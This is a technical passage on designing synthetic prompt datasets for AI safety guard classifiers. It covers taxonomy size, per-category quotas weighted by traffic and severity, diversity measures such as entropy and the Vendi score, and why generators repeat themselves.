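The total number of prompts limits how fine a taxonomy can usefully be. The table divides 30,000 requested prompts evenly among three taxonomies of different sizes. It assumes that refusals and filters remove half of the prompts and that the developer sets aside a tenth of the rest for testing.

| Number of classes | Requested per class | Kept per class | Of these, set aside for testing |
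|---|---|---|---|
| 12 categories | 2,500 | 1,250 | 125 |
| 279 leaves | 108 | 54 | 5 |
| 2,416 subcategories | 12 | 6 | less than 1 |

The finest scheme helps rare topics at the expense of common ones. Suppose that the generator, when asked for a broad category, writes about one topic 40% of the time and another once in 1,000 prompts. With 2,500 requests for the category, the common topic gets about 1,000 prompts and the rare one gets two or three. If each topic is instead one of 2,416 leaves, both get 12. That may be too few to show the many ways people ask about the common topic, especially if the 12 prompts are nearly alike.

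A developer can turn this around and work out how many leaves the budget allows. If N is the number of requests, a is the share that survives and m is the smallest number of kept prompts the developer will accept per leaf, then

number of leaves ≤ N · a / m

If half of 30,000 requests produce prompts that are kept, and each leaf needs at least 50 of them, the taxonomy can have at most 300 leaves. The minimum of 50 is arbitrary, and the right number probably varies by topic. Under the same assumptions, 2,416 leaves would require 241,600 requests. With 30,000 requests, a taxonomy about the size of SAGE-RT's looks more sensible than one the size of HaloGuard's.

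The actual budget in *HaloGuard 1.0* is much larger. The harmful policies and their harmless edges have 1,043,314 records, or about 430 per subcategory. Only about 180 of those 430 are in English. Most of the rest are translations, with at most eight per subcategory in any other language. A translation teaches the guard to recognise a request in another language, but it isn't a new request. Many English records are also reworked versions of others, so the number of distinct requests per subcategory is considerably lower than 430.

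### The costs of fine leaves

*HaloGuard 1.0* acknowledges that some cells (combinations of a leaf with other features, such as form or level of detail) may end up with very few prompts. It sets a target for each subcategory and upsamples these cells by using their records more often. The targets help if the generator can meet them. Upsampling gives a rare topic more weight in training but adds no new prompts.

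Another acknowledged drawback of narrower leaves is that similar requests are more likely to end up under different ones. To limit this, the report relies on its lists of easily confused harmless topics and on risk levels for each policy. These help separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they do much less to separate two harmful leaves, such as phishing as a cyberattack and phishing as fraud. A duplicated topic may therefore get twice as many prompts as intended, even if every prompt is correctly marked unsafe.

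The report's answer to label noise is that the labels are binary and a judge checks them. This works well for a guard that learns only "safe" or "unsafe", because a fraud prompt filed under the wrong kind of fraud still has the right label. But HaloGuard learns 75 labels that combine the verdict with a policy category. That matches two labels, safe and unsafe, for each of the 29 harmful policies plus one for each of the 17 benign policies, though the report doesn't explain it that way. A prompt filed under the wrong subcategory of the right policy still gets the right label. If the prompt belongs to another policy, however, the guard learns the wrong category, even though the verdict is correct.

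The report's list of costs omits the work of writing the taxonomy. At ten minutes per leaf, an invented but probably low figure, 2,416 leaves would take about 400 hours. In HaloGuard, each harmful subcategory also needs a specification for a benign counterpart, with four to six real references such as laws, court cases or datasets. A check during development found errors in about 3% of the citations. A model can write the leaves much faster, as one did for SAGE-RT and GUISE, but someone still has to look for duplicates, missing topics and classes that break the rules.

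### Merging twelve hazards into seven

Some developers merge categories instead. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues in Brazil combined the 12 hazards of AILuminate v1.0 into seven classes for small safety classifiers that run on ordinary computer processors. They had an existing guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, label roughly 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, then trained the small models to reproduce those labels.

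They merged a hazard when there was too little public data to support a separate class, as with child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. They also merged hazards that a classifier could recognise by similar features. Violent crimes and weapons became physical harm, and hate and defamation became attacks on an identifiable target. They grouped privacy and intellectual property, as information that shouldn't leak, with a new topic, confidential company information, for which they had no public data.

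Three hazards kept their own classes, although specialized advice became somewhat broader. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept self-harm separate because its signals didn't combine well with those of any other hazard. Self-harm had little public data, and its class stayed small because merging can fix a shortage only when there is a suitable class to merge with.

This approach makes sense for collected data, where a developer can't simply request another 2,000 prompts about self-harm. It would work badly as instructions for a generator. A generator told to write about "physical harm" could produce hundreds of prompts about assaults and none about chemical weapons, and the class would still appear well covered. If a class has too few prompts, it is usually better to request more from the generator, unless the generator refuses to write them.

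### Labels for construction and labels at run time

The finest classes in the data don't have to appear in the model's output. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses its 2,940 subcategories, which it calls construction labels, to decide which prompts to generate and where to look for gaps. These roll up into 490 categories and then into the 75 labels the guard learns. The guard returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict and the main policy category, which an application can ignore if it only needs to block or allow a request.

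A developer could therefore generate prompts from hundreds of leaves and still train a classifier with the seven classes of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, using only a lookup table from leaves to classes. Going from classes back to leaves is much harder. If prompts are labeled only "physical harm", someone has to read or reclassify them to separate violence from weapons. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues can map each of their classes back to its AILuminate hazards, but they describe the conversion as lossy, because a flag for physical harm doesn't show which of the two hazards triggered it.

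Storing the leaf with every prompt is therefore worthwhile, even if the first model trained on the data never uses it. Suppose a developer decides that its guard should now allow questions about buying legal firearms. If those questions have their own leaf, the developer can find them all, change their labels and retrain. Otherwise, the developer must first classify the 2,500 prompts labelled "weapons" again to find them.

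## How many prompts each category receives

Once every prompt is stored with the name of its leaf, a developer can count the prompts in each part of the taxonomy. The early hand-labelled datasets had no quotas, and their counts are very uneven.

### Counts in three training sets

For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues had 6,769 unsafe prompts in six categories. The calculation after the table uses its last column.

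| Category | Unsafe prompts | Share, p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 57.8% | 0.317 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 25.9% | 0.350 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 8.4% | 0.207 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 4.2% | 0.133 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 2.5% | 0.091 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 1.3% | 0.057 |
| Total | 6,769 | 100% | 1.155 |

The two largest categories hold 84% of the unsafe prompts. One way to put the imbalance into a single number is the effective number of categories. This is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, H, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If p_c is the share of prompts in category c, then

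H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

effective number of categories = e^H

If the prompts are spread evenly over K categories, H is ln K and the effective number is K, while if they are all in one category, the effective number is 1. For Llama Guard, H is 1.155, so the effective number is about 3.2, which means the data are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over three categories.

The effective number mostly reflects the big categories. If Inan and colleagues had dropped self-harm, the number would have fallen only from 3.2 to 3.0, so a developer should also look at the smallest count.

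The smallest category here is self-harm, with 89 prompts. A random 3:1 split leaves about 67 of them for fine-tuning and 22 for evaluation. A guard that caught 20 of the 22 would have a measured detection rate of 91%, but the 95% confidence interval would be about 72% to 97%.

Two other training sets have 14 categories each. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh et al., 2024) gives the counts for the larger release of BeaverTails and uses it to test steering a model away from one kind of harm at a time. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* gives the counts for the training set of a guard model trained on Russian and English. Each half of the table is sorted by size, so categories in the same row don't correspond.

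| BeaverTails, training split | Labels | Russian-English guard | Training rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | Cybercrime | 7,621 |
| Non-violent unethical behavior | 59,992 | Offensive language | 6,981 |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 28,769 | Self-harm | 3,742 |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | Discrimination | 2,672 |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | 24,006 | Sexual content | 2,528 |
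| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | Weapons | 1,916 |
| Privacy violation | 14,774 | Drugs | 1,805 |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | Non-violent crime | 1,787 |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | 6,876 | Violence | 1,643 |
| Misinformation on ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | Financial crime | 1,630 |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | Religion | 1,202 |
| Terrorism, organized crime | 2,457 | Child-labor exploitation | 1,051 |
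| Self-harm | 2,024 | Politics | 404 |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | Nazi propaganda | 31 |

The BeaverTails numbers are large partly because they count labels on question-answer pairs, and a pair can have several labels. Ji and colleagues also had several crowdworkers annotate most pairs. Their 333,963 annotations cover 99,734 distinct pairs and 16,851 distinct questions, or about 20 annotations per question. At that rate, the 2,024 self-harm labels would represent about 100 questions. The number could be higher, because a self-harm question with a safe answer gets no self-harm label.

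Violence accounts for 28% of the harm labels and self-harm for 0.7%. The effective number of categories is about 8.2 out of 14, a little over half, as it was for Llama Guard. The two results aren't independent, because both datasets took many of their questions from the same Anthropic red-team collection. Ji and colleagues planned to add data for underrepresented categories such as child abuse and animal abuse. Self-harm and terrorism have even fewer labels than animal abuse, so they need more data too.

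In the newer guard's data, self-harm is the third-largest of 14 categories, with 11% of the rows in them, and the effective number of categories is about 10. The 14 categories cover only 18.2% of the unsafe rows (user requests or model replies). Another 1.5% belong to a category the developers don't name, and the remaining 80% have no category, so the corpus could contain 3,742 self-harm messages or five times as many. The developers mostly balanced safe rows against unsafe ones rather than balancing the categories.

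A guard can perform well on a category with few prompts. Nazi propaganda had only 31 rows, yet the guard's F1 score, which combines missed harms and false alarms, was at least 0.875 for requests in every category reported from a Russian test set, including fascism. The guard may have learned to recognise fascism from the discrimination rows or from the unlabelled ones. The developers also made decisions using that test set, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

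Safe prompts also need a quota. More than half of Llama Guard's prompts (7,228 of 13,997) are safe, but they all share one label, so the counts don't show how many of them mention suicide harmlessly. Too few such prompts would encourage over-refusal.

### Imbalance inside broad categories

Even when the category totals are equal, the topics inside them may not be, as in the earlier example of phishing and fake charities.

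To refine SORRY-Bench's classes, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 sort 3,656 prompts from the ten older datasets, and the results showed this kind of imbalance too. They gave GPT-4 a numbered list of the classes, some with a few examples, and asked it to reply with a single number. They told it twice to choose "Others" when unsure.

Fraud, system intrusion, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented, while self-harm, animal-related crimes and violations involving personal information were scarce. There were more than three times as many fraud prompts as self-harm prompts. A benchmark score averaged over these prompts would therefore depend much more on how a model handles scams than on how it handles questions about suicide.

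These counts depend on how GPT-4 sorted the prompts. The appendix on the classifier gives the full instructions but no error rate. GPT-4 was told to choose "Others" when unsure, which probably removed vague prompts from some classes more than from others. For example, a self-harm request can be indirect, whereas a request for a phishing email is usually obvious. GPT-4 also had to pick one class for every prompt, and the boundaries between some classes are debatable. SORRY-Bench's example of promoting unhealthy behavior concerns eating disorders, which another scheme might count as self-harm.

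These errors could change the ratio but are unlikely to explain all of it. If missed self-harm prompts were the only error, GPT-4 would have to miss about two-thirds of them to turn equal numbers into a threefold gap, which seems implausible for a topic with its own class. The ranking of the mid-sized classes is much less certain, because a few dozen misclassified prompts could reorder them.

The pooled counts also give more weight to large datasets. Do-Not-Answer, one of the sources, has 939 prompts, while SimpleSafetyTests has 100. A topic could therefore look common because one large dataset has many prompts about it, even if the other nine have very few.

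After finding the imbalance, Xie and colleagues built a balanced test set of 440 prompts, ten in each class. Many classes didn't have enough good material after filtering, so nine researchers took about five classes each, reused what they could and wrote the rest. Only 26 of the final prompts are identical to older ones.

Xie and colleagues measured the overlap in vocabulary between two prompts by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across the two. For 75 of the 440 prompts, the closest older prompt had an overlap above 80%. The average was 44.5%. Most of the others may not be wholly new, because the researchers also rewrote prompts to make them specific and to phrase them as instructions. Giving each category the same number of prompts took a lot of writing, even for a set this small.

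The same check works on synthetic data. A developer who generated prompts from 12 broad categories can sort a sample of them into 44 or 279 narrower classes to see what the generator left out. It is best to read a few dozen prompts from each of the smallest classes and from "Others" before trusting the counts.

### Equal quotas and where the tree is cut

The most common rule is to give every category the same number of prompts. AILuminate has two sets of prompts, each with 1,000 prompts for each of its 12 hazards. Ji and colleagues tested their models on 140 prompts, ten for each BeaverTails category, even though their training data were spread very unevenly across the categories. GUISE also uses equal quotas.

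Equal numbers of prompts make sense for comparing categories, because a model's result on self-harm is then about as precise as its result on fraud. The rule also requires no data about users and, at least on the surface, no judgment about which harm matters most. In training, it keeps a rare category from disappearing from the data.

But the developer can apply the rule only after deciding which classes should be equal. Suppose the developer requests 1,000 prompts for a taxonomy with two categories, violence and self-harm. Violence has four leaves (assault, kidnapping, terrorism and cruelty to animals), and self-harm has one.

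| Rule | Each violence leaf | All violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per category | 125 | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Equal per leaf | 200 | 800 (80%) | 200 (20%) |

Both plans are "balanced", but one has two and a half times as many self-harm prompts as the other. If someone later splits self-harm into suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, the equal-leaf rule raises its share of prompts from 20% to 43% (three leaves out of seven), even though the risk hasn't changed.

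Suppose a taxonomy has K categories and L leaves, and category c has L_c of those leaves. Dividing prompts equally among categories gives c a share of 1/K, while dividing them equally among leaves gives it L_c/L, which is larger when c has more leaves than the average category. People tend to subdivide the topics they know well, so dividing equally among leaves can give more prompts to the categories the taxonomy's author knows well.

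The effect is just as large in published schemes. The four schemes below each have a single class for self-harm, so splitting 1,000 harmful prompts equally among classes would give the topic 167 prompts under the 2023 Llama Guard list, 83 under AILuminate, 71 under BeaverTails and 23 under SORRY-Bench.

SORRY-Bench also gives religious promotion the same number of prompts as its broad class for illegal manufacturing. Twenty of its 44 classes, or 45% of the prompts, concern potentially inappropriate topics and unqualified advice. A model's average therefore depends heavily on these disputed topics unless a developer first selects the relevant classes.

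Equal quotas have the opposite weakness. A broad category gets no more prompts than a narrow one, so each of its topics gets fewer. In AILuminate, the six groups of nonviolent crime together get the same quota as defamation alone.

A tree with the same number of branches everywhere avoids the conflict. CatQA, another dataset that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, has 11 categories, with five subcategories each and ten questions per subcategory, so each category gets 50 questions under either rule. GUISE, which always divides by three, works the same way. But real topics don't divide neatly into fives or threes, so the author has to invent some divisions or merge others.

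A compromise is to make each category's quota proportional to the square root of its number of leaves. In the example, violence gets two shares and self-harm one, so self-harm receives 33% of the prompts. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but it limits the effect of careless subdivision while still giving broad categories more prompts.

### Quotas that follow real traffic

A developer with logs of real conversations could instead match each category's share of the prompts to its share of users' harmful requests. The training data would then resemble the harmful requests the model will receive, and most of the effort would go to the categories where most mistakes could happen. This is appealing for a guard model on a consumer product, where a small improvement on a common kind of request affects many people.

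For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 200 harmful prompts to study how 16 models word their refusals. They took candidates from SORRY-Bench and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and sorted them into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3. The core of the set had ten prompts per category, mostly from SORRY-Bench. They then added 60 LMSYS prompts, capping the number from each category so that harms common in the real conversations wouldn't dominate the set.

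The researchers needed the cap because harmful requests in the logs were not spread evenly across categories. They also had to resample SORRY-Bench, because its equal numbers of prompts in 44 classes become unequal when sorted into 14 categories. The final set had 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS. LMSYS prompts therefore seem to have filled at least eight of the 140 core places, probably because SORRY-Bench ran short in some categories or lost prompts when the researchers removed duplicates.

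The models complied fully or partly with 21% of the requests, but this average depends on the mix of categories, which was mostly balanced. Their compliance rate on ordinary LMSYS traffic could be quite different.

The main argument against proportional quotas is that rare requests can be the most serious. If one harmful request in 2,000 is about chemical weapons, a proportional set of 30,000 prompts would include about 15 on that topic. That is too few for a topic where a single failure could matter a great deal.

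The shares are also hard to measure. To find harmful requests in millions of logs, a developer needs a classifier, and harms that the classifier misses get a share of zero. Li and colleagues kept only the prompts their classification marked as unsafe, so the same limitation applies to their work. Logs from one product may be a poor guide to another, and a new product has none. Users also change what they ask as models improve, so last year's shares may be wrong for a model released today.

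For a test set, the developer doesn't really have to choose. It can contain equal numbers of prompts, and the developer can weight the results afterwards. Suppose a guard misses 2% of requests in a category that makes up 95% of harmful traffic and 30% in a category that makes up the other 5%. The plain average of the two error rates is 16%, while the traffic-weighted rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

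The first number can reveal a category where the guard often fails, and the second is an estimate of how often the guard will fail in practice. With a purely proportional test set, the second category might have too few prompts to measure the 30%.

Weighting is less useful in training because, like upsampling, it adds no new prompts to the 15 about chemical weapons.

### Quotas weighted by severity

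The last option is to give more prompts to worse harms. This matches most people's priorities and adds prompts for the rare categories that get few under proportional quotas. None of the datasets above has a published quota of this kind, so the case for it is theoretical.

Choosing the weights is difficult. If a developer decides that help with a chemical weapon is 1,000 times worse than help with shoplifting and allocates prompts in that proportion, a dataset with those two topics would contain almost nothing about shoplifting. Severity also varies within a category. A joke about revenge and a plan for a shooting both count as violence, so a single weight for the category would apply equally to both. This is one reason to make severity a separate axis.

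Severe harms may not need more examples than milder ones. A model could learn to recognise blunt requests for nerve gas from a few dozen prompts but need thousands to tell tax planning from tax fraud. A quota based on severity alone does not account for how hard each category is to learn.

A rough calculation shows how traffic and severity might combine. Let f_c be how often users make harmful requests in category c, s_c how bad each failure is, and n_c the number of training prompts. Assume that the error rate in a category is inversely proportional to n_c, so that doubling the prompts halves the errors. This is a convenient assumption and not a measured law. The total remaining harm is then proportional to

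Σ_c f_c · s_c / n_c

With a fixed total number of prompts, moving one prompt between categories stops helping when f_c · s_c / n_c² is the same for all of them. The best quota is therefore

n_c ∝ √(f_c · s_c)

In this invented example, harmful requests about violence are 16 times as common as those about self-harm, but each failure on a self-harm request does four times as much harm. The table shows ways to divide 900 prompts between the two categories and compares the harm remaining under each with that under the best split.

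| Quota proportional to | Violence | Self-harm | Remaining harm (best = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 847 | 53 | 2.36 |
| Severity | 180 | 720 | 2.36 |
| Nothing (equal categories) | 450 | 450 | 1.11 |
| Traffic × severity | 720 | 180 | 1.11 |
| √(traffic × severity) | 600 | 300 | 1.00 |

Allocating prompts by traffic alone or by severity alone leaves more than twice as much harm as the best split. Equal quotas leave only 11% more harm than the best split, and they require no estimate of traffic or severity. That is a decent argument for using them as a default when the common harms are the milder ones. They work less well if a category is both common and severe, because that category would then get far too few prompts.

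Real error rates won't follow the formula closely. They usually level off, especially if the extra prompts are nearly alike, and training on one category can help with another, as it may have done for Nazi propaganda. Still, moderate differences in quota are easier to defend than extreme ones, whichever rule produces them.

A developer can get most of the benefit of these rules by setting a minimum and a cap on the number of prompts per leaf of the taxonomy. If 30,000 prompts are divided among 279 leaves, a minimum of 50 per leaf uses 13,950. The other 16,050 can go to categories that are common in the logs or especially dangerous, with a cap of perhaps 500 per leaf. The minimum still favors categories with many leaves, so the developer needs to check each category's total before generation starts.

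## Why prompts inside one category come out alike

A minimum number of prompts per leaf doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas. Suppose a developer requests 100 prompts about fraud and gets 70 about phishing emails, 20 about fake charities and 10 about romance scams. That meets the quota, but insurance fraud, fake invoices and every other kind of fraud are missing.

The effective number, used earlier to measure balance between categories, also works for the ideas inside one category. The shares here are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

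H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

effective number of ideas = e^H ≈ 2.2

The 100 prompts therefore have slightly more variety than an even split between two ideas. A table of category counts would show only that there are 100 fraud prompts.

### Why the generator repeats itself

Some repetition comes from the generator's training text. People probably write about phishing more often than about fake invoices, so a model trained on web text will too.

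Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, narrows the output further. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate model responses to prefer familiar text. To test for this bias, the researchers used a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, raters tended to score the response that was more probable under a base model as more helpful.

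The paper models the rating of a response y to a prompt x as its true quality plus α · log π_ref(y | x), where π_ref is the base model's probability for the response. A positive α means that raters reward typical text for being typical. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model. Preference training pushes a model towards higher ratings, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to the base model. Among responses of equal quality, the best solution is

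π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Since γ is greater than 1, common responses become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a base model divides its fraud prompts among four equally good ideas in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If γ were 4 (a made-up value) and each idea were a single response, the proportions would become about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. A batch of 100 prompts would then have about a 75% chance of not including the fourth idea at all.

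Preference ratings can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from Tulu-3, an open model family with a saved copy from each training stage. The base model scored 45.4% out of a possible 100%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and to 10.8% after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the variety, even though supervised fine-tuning uses no preference ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a different result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and only preference training reduced it. Which stage reduces variety may depend on the model and the task.

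*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines mode collapse as output that is less varied than the target data, but reports that some models' output is more varied than the target on some datasets. Little of this evidence concerns harmful requests, where refusal training may also push the generator towards milder prompts.

The pipeline also makes prompts alike. If every instruction includes the same three examples, the generator will probably keep copying their topics, length and opening words.

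Separate calls also repeat each other because each one starts without a record of earlier output. This would happen even if the generator were equally likely to pick any idea. If a category contains 50 ideas and each of 100 calls picks one at random, about 7 ideas (50 × 0.98^100) can be expected never to appear. A generator given its earlier prompts could cover all 50 twice. Real generators pick much less evenly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, calls sampling one answer per call "structurally degenerate" and finds that the fault carries over into the totals.

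### Whether several generators help

Using more than one model may not make the prompts much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 responses per model to each request. They turned every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated text. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between responses from the same model was above 0.8, even with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The averages for responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

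Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because two answers to the same request will always have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for the baseline. However, the lowest average similarities between models are close to the baseline. Mixing generators may therefore help more than the raw similarities suggest, although the two papers' figures aren't exactly comparable.

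Counting ideas shows how alike responses are more clearly than measuring similarity does. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and had another model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 604 of the 750 responses. There were 36 other comparisons, but most of the rare ones came from five models that sometimes answered with a list of metaphors. Among responses with a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so responses on other topics should vary more. Even so, a developer who sends the bare instruction "fraud" to 15 generators could easily get phishing prompts from all of them.

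### Measures of variety

No single measure shows whether a category has enough different ideas.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram distinctness | Distinct runs of n words, divided by all runs of n words | Counts paraphrases as variety and falls as the dataset grows |
| Mean pairwise embedding distance | Average of 1 minus cosine similarity over all pairs | Doesn't show how many ideas there are |
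| Cluster count | Number of groups of nearby embeddings | Depends on the algorithm and ignores the size of each group |
| Vendi score | An effective number calculated from all the pairwise similarities | Depends on the embedding model's scale |
| Leaf coverage | Share of leaves with at least one prompt | Ignores variety within a leaf and topics outside the tree |

In *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use n-gram distinctness to describe safety datasets for image generators. They calculate it within each prompt and across a whole dataset, and regard the dataset-wide version as more robust. But their datasets range from 200 to 55,993 prompts, and size alone can change the score a lot.

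Suppose every prompt has 15 words and the writers use 20,000 different words in all. A set of 200 prompts contains 3,000 words, which could all be different, so its single-word score could reach 100%. A set of 55,993 prompts contains about 840,000 words, so its score can't exceed 2.4%. Longer n-grams repeat less, but their scores also tend to fall as a dataset grows. To compare two categories fairly, a developer should draw random samples of the same size from each.

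Mean embedding distance doesn't have this problem, but it can rank datasets in the wrong order. In the fraud example, if prompts with the same idea are 0.1 apart and prompts with different ideas are 0.3 apart, the mean distance for the 70-20-10 split is 0.193. A set of 50 phishing prompts, 50 charity prompts and no romance scams would have a mean of 0.201, so it would get the better score despite containing only two ideas.

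Cluster counts vary with the method. Schaeffer and colleagues clustered metaphors for 12 topics and found 22 to 41 clusters per topic with one algorithm, 6 to 17 with another and 4 to 23 with a third. Jiang and colleagues had seen two main groups of time metaphors in a two-dimensional plot, which leaves out most of the variation. A cluster count can help compare two batches under the same method, but it means little by itself.

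The Vendi score avoids having to draw borders between clusters. A developer makes a table of the similarity between every pair of n prompts, divides each entry by n and calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ_i, which add up to 1. The score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i)

The score equals 1 if all the prompts are identical and the number of prompts if they have no similarity at all. If the fraud prompts are identical within each cluster and completely dissimilar between clusters, the score is 2.2, the same as the effective number of ideas. If the similarity between clusters is 0.7, the score drops to about 1.6, although the ideas and their shares haven't changed. Scores from different embedding models are therefore not comparable.

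Leaf coverage is the easiest to interpret, provided that someone labels the finished prompts independently instead of relying on the leaf stored at generation.

### Distance between prompts and distance between categories

Prompts can be far apart in embedding space and still cover few hazard categories. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) compared methods for training a model to write prompts for safety fine-tuning. Some methods produced prompts with a relatively high mean cosine distance that were still concentrated in a few categories. All three sample prompts from one method were about finding out where somebody lives. Another method rewarded the generator for making its prompts differ in embedding space, but they still varied little in category. This is plausible because embeddings also reflect wording and format, so a generator can increase the distance without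 changing the subject.

The paper therefore adds a measure called categorical distance. The guard model Llama Guard 2 assigns each prompt to a category, which becomes a list of zeros with a single 1 in that category's position. The cosine distance between two such lists is 0 if the prompts share a category and 1 if they don't. For a large dataset, the mean over all pairs is approximately

1 − Σ_c p_c²

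where p_c is the share of prompts in category c. A set that is 90% privacy and 10% hate scores 0.18, while an even split over ten categories scores 0.90. The score depends on the guard's labels, so any labelling mistakes affect it.

Categorical distance has the opposite problem, since it ignores differences between prompts in the same category. The GUISE set in *REINS* scores 0.80 on its own five categories, and it would score the same if each category were one prompt copied 180 times. Any balanced dataset would likewise keep its score if each category repeated a single prompt, so a developer needs one measure across categories and another within each leaf category.

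### Narrower instructions

The most direct remedy is to name the missing idea in the instruction, as with tax fraud earlier. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a subcategory, its description and one "pinpoint" topic, such as body shaming, and asked it to write three requests at a time. They don't report how much the pinpoint topics alone increased variety.

Their instruction also asks for "diverse" requests, but general wording like this seems to have much less effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other ways of asking for a metaphor, including asking the model to avoid clichés and to write as a poet known for startling images. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. The effective number of directions in which the embeddings vary within each model rose from 17 to 29 under the poet instruction, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could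 easily be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. However, that model couldn't classify around 40% of the responses to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% for the original wording, so the idea counts are uncertain.

### Showing the generator its earlier output

When a developer asks for several prompts in one call, the generator can take the first into account when it writes the second. In verbalized sampling, the developer also asks for a probability with each item, and can request only items with a probability below, say, 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that the most typical answer to a request for one joke is a stock joke, whereas a request for jokes with probabilities leads the model to produce something closer to the range it learned from its original training text.

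The researchers tested several ways of asking, using the same total number of items for each. For jokes, people rated how varied each pair was on a scale from 1 to 4. For mathematics, two generators wrote 1,000 questions with each method, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the results.

| Way of asking | Variety of jokes (1–4) | Mathematics accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
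| One item per call | 1.83 | 30.6% |
| Five items in a list | 2.93 | 34.3% |
| One item per turn in a continuing conversation | Not rated | 33.2% |
| Five items with probabilities | 3.01 | 36.1% |
| Five items with probabilities, over several turns | Not rated | 37.5% |

The small models averaged 32.8% without the extra training, so questions written one at a time made them slightly worse. For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list rather than from adding probabilities. The benefit of probabilities is also less certain on other tasks. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain list scored 93% for coverage, a version with probabilities 87%, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt 78%. With a small Llama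 model, the scores were 92%, 94% and 89%.

A list of about five is therefore a sensible default, with or without probabilities. None of these results comes from generating harmful prompts, so we don't know how large the gain would be in a safety pipeline.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many items at once, so the length of a list is limited. A category with 2,500 prompts would need 500 separate lists of five, and each list could begin with phishing. Requesting the lists in one continuing conversation helps, but the record of earlier prompts soon becomes long and takes a lot of compute to process. Summarising the earlier prompts as a short list of ideas and telling the generator to choose something else takes less compute.

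### Varied examples and real users' style

If the instruction contains examples, the developer can change them from call to call. A pool of 50 prompts gives 19,600 different sets of three. The pool has to be varied, because 50 phishing prompts would produce more phishing no matter how often the examples changed. Rao and colleagues sometimes included examples to make the prompts more diverse, but they don't report a separate measurement for this step either.

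The real prompt that *HaloGuard 1.0* adds to its instructions is a form of style anchoring. Real messages can be abrupt, misspelled or full of irrelevant background, and a generator rarely writes like that unprompted. Anchoring should help a guard recognise the way people type, but it probably adds few new ideas. Ten phishing requests in ten styles will improve the n-gram and embedding scores even though they all ask for help with phishing.

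Another option is to add real messages directly to the training set. WildGuard's includes 944 harmful and 944 benign prompts from public chat logs. Rao and colleagues report that each component of their data contributed to the guard's success. That supports adding real prompts, but it doesn't show that imitating their style works equally well.

Developers can also compare synthetic prompts with real messages. A developer could take 100 of each from the same category and calculate the effective number of ideas in each set. If real users mostly ask about phishing too, some of the concentration is realistic, and the developer can decide whether the rarer ideas deserve extra prompts anyway.

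### Removing near-duplicates

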